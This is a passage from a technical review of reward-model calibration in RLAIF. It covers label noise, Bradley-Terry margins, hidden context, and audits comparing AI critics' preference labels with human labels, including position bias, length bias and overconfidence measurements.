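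Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every p* is known. Approximate calibration is more manageable because the number of functions needed grows no faster than 1/ε. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove functions whose outputs are far from the population's preferences while reducing calibration by only a limited amount.

No ensemble can recover the real groups from pairwise shares alone. If half of a population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that a model's predictions can be calibrated on pairs and still be wrong about how often each full ranking occurs.

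### When the reasons for a preference are hidden

Most developers train one reward model on everyone's labels, without recording who chose what or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It can be the labeller's identity, the instructions they were following or a lapse of attention.

Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning a comparison with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

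Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 80% of users gain 1 point from the other content and nothing from the grant information, while 20% gain 10 points from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. That margin is perfectly calibrated, but it reflects only how many people prefer each answer, not how much the choice matters to them.

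AI labels also have hidden context. In Constitutional AI, the reward model's input did not include the principle behind each comparison or whether the label was for harmlessness or helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues count such mixed objectives as hidden context. To address it, they propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread reveals conflicting standards.

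The Borda result is weaker when pairs are not drawn uniformly, as in most preference training, where a particular policy generates the answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. From each pair of possible outcomes, a truthful judge chose the one closer to what had happened. Most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, and the order that best fitted the judge's choices differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 situations.

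The experiment also shows that an outcome can win comparisons without being probable. The model's predictions were accurate at the start, but Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the enumerated simulations. Such an outcome can still win a comparison by being nearer to the truth than its rival. More comparisons did not help, but a training objective that took the judge's rule into account avoided the shift. Shi and colleagues studied one small model on one task, with no human preferences involved, but the distinction still applies to human preferences. A reward calibrated to preferences predicts which answer people will choose, not the probability that the answer is true.

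### How label noise sets the margins

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that training moves a reward model's predicted probabilities towards the win rates in its labels. Those win rates reflect any mistakes in the labels.

Suppose a share q of people really prefer A, but each recorded label has a probability e of being the wrong way round because of a slip or a misreading. A label for A can arise from a preference for A recorded correctly, with probability (1 − e)q, or from a preference for B recorded wrongly, with probability e(1 − q). Adding the two gives

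q′ = e + (1 − 2e)q

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) uses an equivalent formula for labels that the researchers flip on purpose to protect labellers' privacy. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The loss is greatest where people agree most:

| True share preferring A | Margin without flips | Margin at e = 0.1 | Margin at e = 0.2 |
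|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 |

When a fraction e of labels is flipped, even unanimous preferences can't produce a margin above ln((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 at e = 0.2. Clamping labels to between 20% and 80%, as Bai and colleagues tried, gives the same ceiling. Unlike clamping, though, flipping keeps preferences of 0.9 and 0.99 distinct.

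If a developer knows e, inverting the formula recovers the true share: (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a similar correction into the training loss, so that the effect of random flips cancels on average. Estimating e is harder, because a recorded share of 0.74 could mean that 74% of people prefer A and every label is correct, or that 90% prefer A and a fifth of the labels are wrong. Only a pattern across many comparisons can distinguish these cases. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates a flip rate for recorded preferences, notes that this is possible only when the rate is below one half. At one half, the labels are random. The rate must also be estimated on comparisons held out of training, because a reward model that has partly memorised the errors makes them look rarer than they are.

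A constant flip rate is a simplification, because people are more likely to choose the worse of two answers when the answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who pick the better answer with probability σ(kΔr), where Δr is the true difference in reward and k is higher for more careful labellers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also makes flips more frequent in close cases and calls this more realistic than uniform noise. Under the σ(kΔr) rule, the learned margin is kΔr, so careless labelling shrinks every margin by the same factor and a developer can compensate by changing β. Constant flips shrink large margins by a larger factor than small ones, so no single β can correct them all.

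Hard labels from a consistent critic lack this random noise. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a hard label sets the target probability at 1, which a reward model can reach only with an infinite margin. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models whose probabilities drift towards 1 in this way, and adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting margin finite. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that when preferences are nearly deterministic, a policy trained with direct preference optimisation may overfit the labels and ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

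In practice the margin stays finite, because training stops or because similar pairs have conflicting labels. Its size then depends on how predictable the critic is. If a reward model learns to predict 98% of a critic's choices on some type of pair, its margins there will be about 3.9, whether 98% of people would make those choices or only 60%.

### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, which suggests that a few human labels can be more accurate than any number of AI ones. Suppose an AI critic puts the share of people who prefer answer A at 0.83 when it is really 0.73. Its squared error is 0.01 however many labels it produces. The average of n independent human labels on comparisons of that kind has an expected squared error of 0.73 × 0.27 / n, which falls to the critic's 0.01 at about n = 20.

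This arithmetic treats human noise as honest disagreement, but some of it comes from recording errors, which more labels don't correct. A 20% flip rate turns a true probability of 0.9 into 0.74, even with ten thousand labels. With enough data, random flips don't change the ranking of answers, but they harm calibration by biasing every probability towards one half.

Human labels also have the ordinary kind of bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a small set of trusted examples to find training labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies that seemed to favour long or sycophantic answers. Annotators then judged the flagged pairs again without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that labeller biases are not uncommon in real data, although its authors were among the annotators and opinions about helpfulness vary. Crowdworkers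 in Anthropic's earlier project also showed bias when they rewarded evasive replies.

AI critics are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran the same comparisons 50 times each on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the critic's own majority. The median was only 4% to 6%, but 28% of questions were above 20%. The order of the answers varied between runs, so position bias may explain some of the reversals. The two critics' majority verdicts matched on 76% of questions, and rewording the prompt changed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. Yagubyan used only 29 questions, and chose pairs that were close, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary training data.

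The steady verdicts in that study are as much of a problem as the unstable ones. When the critics saw the two answers separately, they scored them almost equally, with an average gap of 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet a reward model trained on verdicts that reverse 5% of the time would learn a reward margin of 2.9. Repeating a critic's judgement many times measures how consistently it prefers one answer, which may have little to do with how many people share that preference. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) accordingly models a critic's vote as subject to both bias and random noise.

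How biased human labels are depends on the target. If the aim is to match the people who did the labelling, their labels are unbiased by definition, apart from slips, and any systematic difference between the critic's labels and theirs is the critic's error. If the aim is to match a wider population, or what people would prefer after checking the facts, both sources can be biased, and the human labels aren't necessarily closer to the target. Lambert's rule is a reasonable starting point for the first aim but offers little guidance for the second.

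### Why calibration on average is not enough

Suppose a critic gives its pick a probability of 0.7 in each of a large set of comparisons. In half of them it picks the longer answer, and people agree 60% of the time. In the other half it picks the shorter answer, and people agree 80% of the time. Overall, people agree with 70% of the picks, so the critic is perfectly calibrated at 0.7.

If the mix changes so that the critic favours the longer answer in 90% of the comparisons, people agree with only 62% of its picks, even though the critic itself is the same. The two errors used to cancel, but now one outweighs the other. A developer could cause this by choosing which pairs to label, and a policy could cause it by learning to write longer answers. The reward pushes the policy towards longer answers, since a label of 0.7 sets a margin of 0.85, whereas the human share of 0.6 would set 0.41. With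 β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 5.4 instead of 2.25.

Thies and colleagues describe the same weakness in weather forecasts. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the two are equally common, and it rains on 20% of days with the first and 40% of days with the second, then it rains on 30% of these days overall. The 0.3 matches the overall frequency but is wrong for each forecast. Stronger definitions of calibration rule this out by requiring the probabilities to match the frequencies for each full forecast, but testing them takes far more data. For a critic of answers, the equivalent would be to check calibration separately by length, topic and style, and a developer can check only the features they think of.

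Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give the general form. Their setting is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that will be most informative. They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Training it is then a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues explain. Let δ be the critic's probability minus the human share for a comparison, and X the difference in features. The residual bias on a set of comparisons is the average of δX, which measures how hard the AI labels push the feature weights away from the values that human labels would give them. When the comparisons shift from a reference distribution ν to a selected distribution ξ, this bias becomes

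b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω − 1) · δ · X]

where ω is how many times more common a comparison is after selection than before.

In the length example, δ is +0.1 when the critic picks the longer answer and −0.1 when it picks the shorter one. Suppose politeness is the reward model's only feature, and the critic's pick is always one unit more polite, so X = 1. Before selection, the errors cancel and b_ν = 0. Raising the share of longer picks from 50% to 90% makes ω 1.8 for those comparisons and 0.2 for the rest. The second term is then ½ × 0.8 × 0.1 + ½ × (−0.8) × (−0.1) = 0.08. The reward model now overvalues politeness, although the critic's errors were about length.

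If the reward model's only input is length instead, X is +1 when the pick is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The product δX is 0.1 in both cases, so the bias is 0.1 before any selection. Du and colleagues state explicitly that calibration on the reference set does not guarantee that b_ν is zero. A critic can pass a calibration test and still cause a reward model to overvalue length on the same comparisons used in the test.

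Xia and colleagues derive a similar expression for a critic's estimate of how often a trained policy beats its starting model. If the human-labelled answers came from that starting model, the error in the estimate is

bias = E[(AI label − human label) · π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)]

where A is the answer standing in for the trained policy's output and each label is 1 if it favours A. An answer that the policy has become 20 times as likely to write counts 20 times as much. The same expression offers a correction, because a developer can estimate the bias from a sample of pairs that have both kinds of label and subtract it. But the estimate then rests heavily on the few human-labelled answers that resemble what the policy now writes, so it is least reliable when the policy has moved furthest from its starting point.

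## Agreement audits: AI labels and human labels on the same comparisons

In an agreement audit, a critic chooses between pairs of answers that people have already labelled, and the auditor counts how often its choice matches theirs. The test is easy to run because it reuses old human labels and needs no training. Guessing scores 50%. If the critic gives a probability, the auditor rounds it to a choice before counting, so 0.51 and 0.99 for the same answer count the same.

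### Google's audit of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues audited three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023 that is now several generations old. On Reddit summaries, the largest model matched the human label in 78.0% of pairs, the middle one in 73.8% and the smallest in 62.7%.

Position bias accounts for some of the gap between the critics. It decided 18% of the largest critic's pairs, 21% of the middle one's and 56% of the smallest's. In those pairs, the critic's verdict changed with the order of the options, so the averaged label depends on which verdict came with more confidence. If those labels matched people's choices only half the time, the largest critic would have to match people in 84% of the remaining pairs to reach its overall score, and the smallest in 79%. The gap between them would shrink from 15 points to 5. This comparison probably makes the smallest critic look better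 than it is, because the pairs on which its verdict stays the same are likely to be the easy ones.

The wording of the prompt mattered less than the size of the critic. Simply asking the critic to pick the better summary gave 76.1% agreement with human labels. Adding a detailed definition of a good summary and asking for written reasoning gave 78.0%, the best result. For helpful replies, asking for written reasoning raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%. For harmless replies, two worked examples raised it from 69.4% to 72.1%, but examples lowered agreement on the other two tasks, and using eight reduced it to 69.8% on summaries. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

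Lee and colleagues also had the critic write 16 rationales for each judgement and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0%, with a single rationale written without random sampling, to 76.2% at a sampling temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0. Higher temperatures make the text more random. Averaging probably didn't cause the drop, because four rationales scored within 0.4 points of 16. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning, but they did not test a single rationale at the higher temperatures, which would have shown whether sampling or averaging was responsible.

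### Is 78% as good as a person?

Lee and colleagues compared their 78% with human agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues, where researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. They concluded that the critic did well in absolute terms, but the figures describe different pairs. Lee and colleagues kept only the summary comparisons in which the labeller felt sure, with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. The human rates cover pairs at every level of confidence, except those on which someone had no preference. They also come from pairs in which the same 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries.

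Stiennon and colleagues defined high-confidence labels as those above a threshold, set for each labeller, where they expected 80% agreement with the researchers. Lee and colleagues used a fixed cut-off instead, but the earlier definition suggests that the right human figure for their pairs is around 80%. If so, the critic came close to human agreement without exceeding it.

Human agreement varies a great deal with the pairs being compared, so an AI labeller's agreement score means little without a human score on the same pairs. In the summarisation project, human agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the best labellers comparing a model's summary with one written by a Reddit user. On news articles, labellers agreed only 66.9% of the time.

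Reward models trained on human labels provide another benchmark because they show how well a model can predict people's choices. For helpful replies, Lee and colleagues' human-labelled reward model matched 76.0% of held-out human labels, while their critic matched at most 69.1% on its own sample of the same data. Human inconsistency alone therefore can't explain the critic's errors on that task. For harmless replies, the reward model and the critic with its best prompt both scored 72.1%.

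Agreement between two people is also not the highest score a critic can get. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A on every pair. Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but a critic that always picks A matches a random person 80% of the time. More generally, let d be the popular answer's lead, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two people agree with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the popular answer matches one person's choice with probability (1 + d)/2. If two people agree on a share a of all pairs, the best possible critic's agreement with a single label lies between

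a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit applies when every pair splits people in the same proportion. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on 72% of their training pairs, so the best possible score there is between 72% and 83%. A critic can therefore score above the human rate of 72% and still be well below the best possible score.

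Using a majority vote as the standard makes the comparison even more lopsided. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Llama 3.1 70B on a specialist task. It found that agreement between the critics and the annotators' majority was higher than average agreement between two annotators, but warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable because voting removes much of the individual noise. With the same 80–20 split, a critic that always picks A would match a three-person majority 90% of the time, while a fourth person would match it only 74% of the time. The critic's 90% is fairly compared with the fourth person's 74%, not with the 68% agreement between two individuals.

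*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined this problem in critics of code summaries and commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program). It grouped the items by how much the human raters agreed and compared the critics with a matched human baseline in each group. Where raters disagreed, scoring critics against one pooled label often made them appear to match or surpass people.

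### Audits from 2026

Several recent audits measured agreement between people on the same task. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had non-expert volunteers compare the helpfulness of answers to engineering and cooking questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and a critic whether a reply broke a given rule. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three critics and two annotators decide whether claims from AI search systems were supported.

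| Judgement | Critic and person agree | Two people agree | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer, engineering | 62–78% | 69.3% | 60 |
| More helpful answer, cooking | 62–80% | 77.2% | 60 |
| Reply breaks a rule | 86.7% | 88.9% | 90 |
| Claim is supported | 80.4–95.0% | 87.8% | 203 |

On these tasks, critics agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The samples are too small for a stronger conclusion. With 60 items, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a substantial gap could go undetected.

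Agreement in the last row also varied with the annotator. The three critics, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, agreed with one annotator on 90.1–95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4–90.2%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the difference.

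Yes-or-no judgements need a further check, because agreement can be high by chance. If 95% of answers meet a rubric criterion, a critic that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A critic that approves everything has a kappa of 0. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the critic and people and 0.76 between people, so chance does not explain the high agreement. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a critic on answers from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other recent models. But on two of its criteria, nearly all the labels were the same, and kappa was low despite high agreement.

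Agreement also depends on the subject. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested two reward models on votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of different AI models. One was Arena's own, which had learned from more than five million human preferences. The other was a smaller public model from the Skywork series, whose training data people and AI models had curated together. The scores are the share of pairs in which each model picked the user's choice, with ties excluded:

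| Subject | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Both models did well on mathematics, perhaps because users usually prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Outside mathematics, even the model trained on millions of votes from the same site got more than a quarter of users' choices wrong. The public model scored low, although in Weng and colleagues' comparison a sibling of it scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, a test of factuality, safety and similar qualities, ahead of every system except their own. A high score on a standard benchmark may therefore not mean close agreement with users. The experiment on users' votes does not isolate the effect of AI-curated data, because Arena's model was also four times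 as large and had been trained on data from the population that supplied the test labels.

Privacy judgments are more subjective. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked four critics, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge how AI agents handled personal information, and the critics often disagreed. Showing them human annotations for the same prompt reduced disagreement between every pair of critics and brought their verdicts closer to the researchers' own labels. One version of the critics' instructions included human labels for the response under review, which partly revealed the answer. Another included only the labels for a different response to the same prompt. This second version is closer to what a developer could do in training, collecting a few human labels per prompt and having a critic judge the rest.

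### Critics see fewer ties

Most audits leave out ties or never let raters declare one, but Weng and colleagues allowed them. Three non-experts and four AI critics (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5) compared a model's answers to 150 prompts before and after training on the team's rubric-based reward. The judges were not told which answers were which.

| Majority verdict | People | Critics |
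|---|---|---|
| Trained model better | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| Tie | 40.7% | 23.3% |
| Original model better | 8.7% | 13.3% |

Without the ties, people favoured the trained model in 85% of pairs, and the critics favoured it in 83%. But in at least 26 of the 150 pairs, the critics' majority picked a winner where the people's majority did not. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever a critic reversed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers.

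People may have called some pairs ties because they missed a real difference, and three raters are too few to rule that out. But if users would find the answers equally good, the critics' choices would add preferences that users do not have.

### Length, style and self-preference

High average agreement can hide a bias that affects only some pairs. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward model scored the edited version higher. It did in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% of cases in which a separate group of people preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. That reward model was trained on human labels, so length bias is not unique to AI feedback.

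AI critics can also be misled by surface appearance. Mukherjee and Sitaram's critics agreed with people less than half the time when the worse answer looked better, so training on their labels for such pairs would push a policy toward worse answers.

Critics also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, reviews earlier research on this self-preference. Critics can recognise their own output, and later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is to them as well as to which model wrote it. Using a critic from another company may therefore remove only part of the bias.

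In RLAIF, both answers in a pair often come from the same policy, so an AI labeller's preference for one model over another would cancel out. A preference for familiar text could still affect the label, because one answer may be phrased more predictably than the other. An audit on pairs from many different models could miss this effect or exaggerate it.

### How stable are the human labels?

An audit treats the human label as the correct answer, but people's choices can be fragile. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps,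 and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

In one trial, the participant chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment undermines the idea that a written justification confirms a label, since people readily justified choices they had not made. It does not show that 91% of human labels are wrong, because the participants had made their choices before the swap, and ordinary labelling involves no swaps. The page also showed only one reply, so they could not compare the two again.

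Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies only 56.1% of the time, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If both sets of labels came from the same population, 56.1% agreement would mean that no reward model could match them more than 67% of the time. But on the same data, Lee and colleagues' reward models trained on human labels reached 76.0% for helpful replies and 72.1% for harmless ones. The original labels are therefore more consistent than Wu's result suggests. Wu's participants may have been less careful or had different standards, or their pairs may have been harder.

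*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that both people and AI models express significantly different preferences when asked for ratings rather than rankings. It also notes that Ouyang and colleagues reached their 73% agreement rate after selecting labellers who agreed with the researchers. Unselected raters would probably agree less, and paid raters who use AI themselves would make it even harder to compare human and AI labels.

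Wu also tested 15 language models by telling them, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the reply they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on their earlier written reasoning to reject the claim. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead pressed the models to change their minds, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. A critic that labels each pair once faces neither situation, but one that discusses its verdict with a user or another model might.

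### What an agreement rate leaves out

Random labelling errors largely cancel out in training, unlike consistent ones, but both kinds lower the agreement rate equally. An auditor therefore has to examine the errors themselves to tell which kind they are.

The drug discovery study compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, its AI critic, with human annotators on 30 questions. On completeness, the critic differed from the annotators' majority seven times and was one step stricter each time. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way only 1 time in 64. On structural clarity, the critic was consistently one step too generous. The study suggests that the critic followed the exact wording of the criteria while the annotators judged practical usefulness.

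Only the differences between scores matter, so a critic can be equally strict with every answer without doing harm, but it does damage if it is stricter with some kinds of answer than with others. Establishing that a critic is uneven in this way takes more than 30 questions.

Adding more critics helps only if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes one study in which a panel of small critics from different model families agreed with human ratings better than a single large critic, so the small critics did not share all their errors. It also describes two small critics whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human ratings.

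An agreement rate is also a poor guide to the size of the margins. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, although its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed. The larger model's average margin halved at about 33%. Random reversals usually shrink the margins but leave the ranking intact.

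The reversals also biased the reward model toward longer answers. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39. At half, the labels carried no useful signal, and the reward model ranked answers partly by length. Random errors in the labels can therefore cause systematic errors in the reward.

The harm from labelling errors also depends on which comparisons they affect. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. People and critics are also most likely to disagree on close pairs, but an overall agreement rate counts all pairs equally.

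Lee and colleagues' 78.0% agreement rate doesn't measure the critic's calibration either, because they rounded each soft label to a single choice before comparing it with the human label.

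## Calibration measurements on fixed comparisons

Researchers measure calibration by comparing a model's predicted preference probabilities, which an agreement audit rounds to a single choice, with how often the reference labels match the predicted preference. Published results show that reward models trained on human labels can be well calibrated against further labels from the same people, while AI critics range from roughly calibrated to severely overconfident. However, these results come from different data and reference labels. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of reward model on the same pairs, so fixed data do not yet settle whether AI-labelled rewards are as calibrated as human-labelled ones.

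### Reward models trained on human labels

The main evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's project before Constitutional AI. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 of these comparisons. To test calibration, they held out 35% of the comparisons and checked how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring reply for each margin between the two scores. In a calibrated model, these shares follow the logistic curve, with 73% at a margin of 1 and 88% at a margin of 2.

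Reward models trained only on helpfulness followed the curve closely, and the researchers called them "very well calibrated". Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than predicted. The paper plots these results but doesn't report an ECE.

The test was favourable to the model because the held-out labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. Good calibration on more labels of the same kind mainly shows that the model had enough data and did not overfit. A reward model trained on AI labels might be equally well calibrated against further AI labels, but the relevant test for RLAIF is calibration against human labels.

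Even the human-labelled models were probably less well calibrated against people other than their labellers. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time, and the largest human-labelled model agreed with the researchers only slightly more often than that. The model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the researchers, so probabilities calibrated to the crowdworkers' choices would have been somewhat too confident for the researchers' choices.

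The data also excluded ties and all comparisons in which the crowdworker chose the weakest strength of preference. Including them would probably move the observed shares towards one half, so the same margins would look too large.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* also reports that the reward models became less calibrated at high scores, and attributes this to a shortage of training data in that range. Some of the supporting evidence is ambiguous. A later reward model matched 74% of labels on replies from the earliest assistant, 70% on replies that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on replies from policies trained by reinforcement learning. This drop is a sign of miscalibration only if the score margins did not shrink to match. Two good replies tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be right only 60% of the time when the scores differ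 by 0.4.

The 52-billion-parameter reward model made a few clearer errors on unfamiliar text. On a separate set of comparisons written by researchers, it chose the better reply 86% of the time but strongly preferred the worse one in three cases. In one of these, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admits to not knowing, while the worse reply is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model was trained only on model-written replies, so its good calibration on those gave little assurance about its calibration on replies written by researchers.

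Other papers use "calibrated" in different senses. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes its reward models as "well calibrated with human preference". The evidence is that average scores tracked the quality ratings that three reviewers gave each answer on a seven-point scale. That supports using the score to rate single answers, but it does not show that 73% of people prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher than another.

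*InfAlign* (2024) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels was miscalibrated on most of ten prompts. This need not contradict Anthropic's own result, because the two tests define calibration differently. *InfAlign* compares each answer's score with its rank among 100 answers from the starting policy, so the best should score near 1 and the middle one 0.5. If all 100 answers were about equally good, their ranks would still spread from 0 to 1, but a reward model calibrated to people's choices, as in Anthropic's test, would give them nearly equal scores.

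### The plot in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues plotted the calibration of the 52-billion-parameter critic that supplied their AI harmlessness labels. They called its probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated" but again did not report an ECE. The largest human-labelled reward model is the same size and comes from the same company, so it is tempting to compare the two plots.

The reference labels are very different, though. Anthropic's researchers wrote the critic's test questions and decided which reply was better. If the critic is right on 80% of the questions where it gives a probability of 0.8, that probability matches the researchers' verdicts, but 80% of crowdworkers might not agree with its choices, let alone 80% of the public. On some of the newer questions, the researchers preferred a harmless and helpful reply to an evasive one, whereas the crowdworkers in the earlier project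 had rewarded evasion.

The test was also small, with 221 older questions and 217 harder new ones. The plot may cover all 438 or only the new ones, so ten equal groups would have about 44 or 22 questions each. A group with a true rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 or 9 percentage points, so the plot could easily fail to show a moderate error.

The plot shows how well calibrated the critic's labels are, but the reward model trained on them could be better or worse calibrated. Bai and colleagues tested human-labelled reward models and AI critics on the same 438 questions, but compared only their accuracy, not their calibration.

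### Overconfident critics

More recent tests have found much larger calibration errors. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 critics on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. Each critic gave a verdict and a confidence. ECE ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B to 0.742 for the much smaller Mistral-Nemo. The three most accurate critics also had the three lowest ECEs.

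GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and had an ECE of 39.3%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 89%. A label of 0.89 sets a target margin of 2.1, but an accuracy of about 50% would justify a margin of about zero.

The way researchers obtain the confidence makes a difference, but no method was consistently better:

| Critic | Stated confidence | Share of ten repeated verdicts | Token probabilities |
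|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.0% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 74.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% |

Stated confidence gave the lowest ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, while token probabilities gave the lowest for Mistral-Nemo. RLAIF usually takes soft labels from token probabilities, and these results give no reason to assume that such labels are calibrated.

Six of the 14 critics were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. This is probably because JudgeBench's standard procedure shows each pair in both orders and combines the verdicts, so a critic whose verdict changes with the order can be marked wrong. If Tian and colleagues compared the confidence of a single verdict with this stricter score, some of the apparent overconfidence is position bias. JudgeBench also defines the right answer by factual correctness,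 and people sometimes prefer the wrong answer.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked critics for the probability that a single answer was correct, on eight tasks that included mathematics, coding and summarisation. Most of the reference labels came from automatic rules. The eight main critics, all open models with at most about 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score of 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a critic would get by always answering 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, although each came from only 24 answers.

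### Recalibration on one task may not carry over to another

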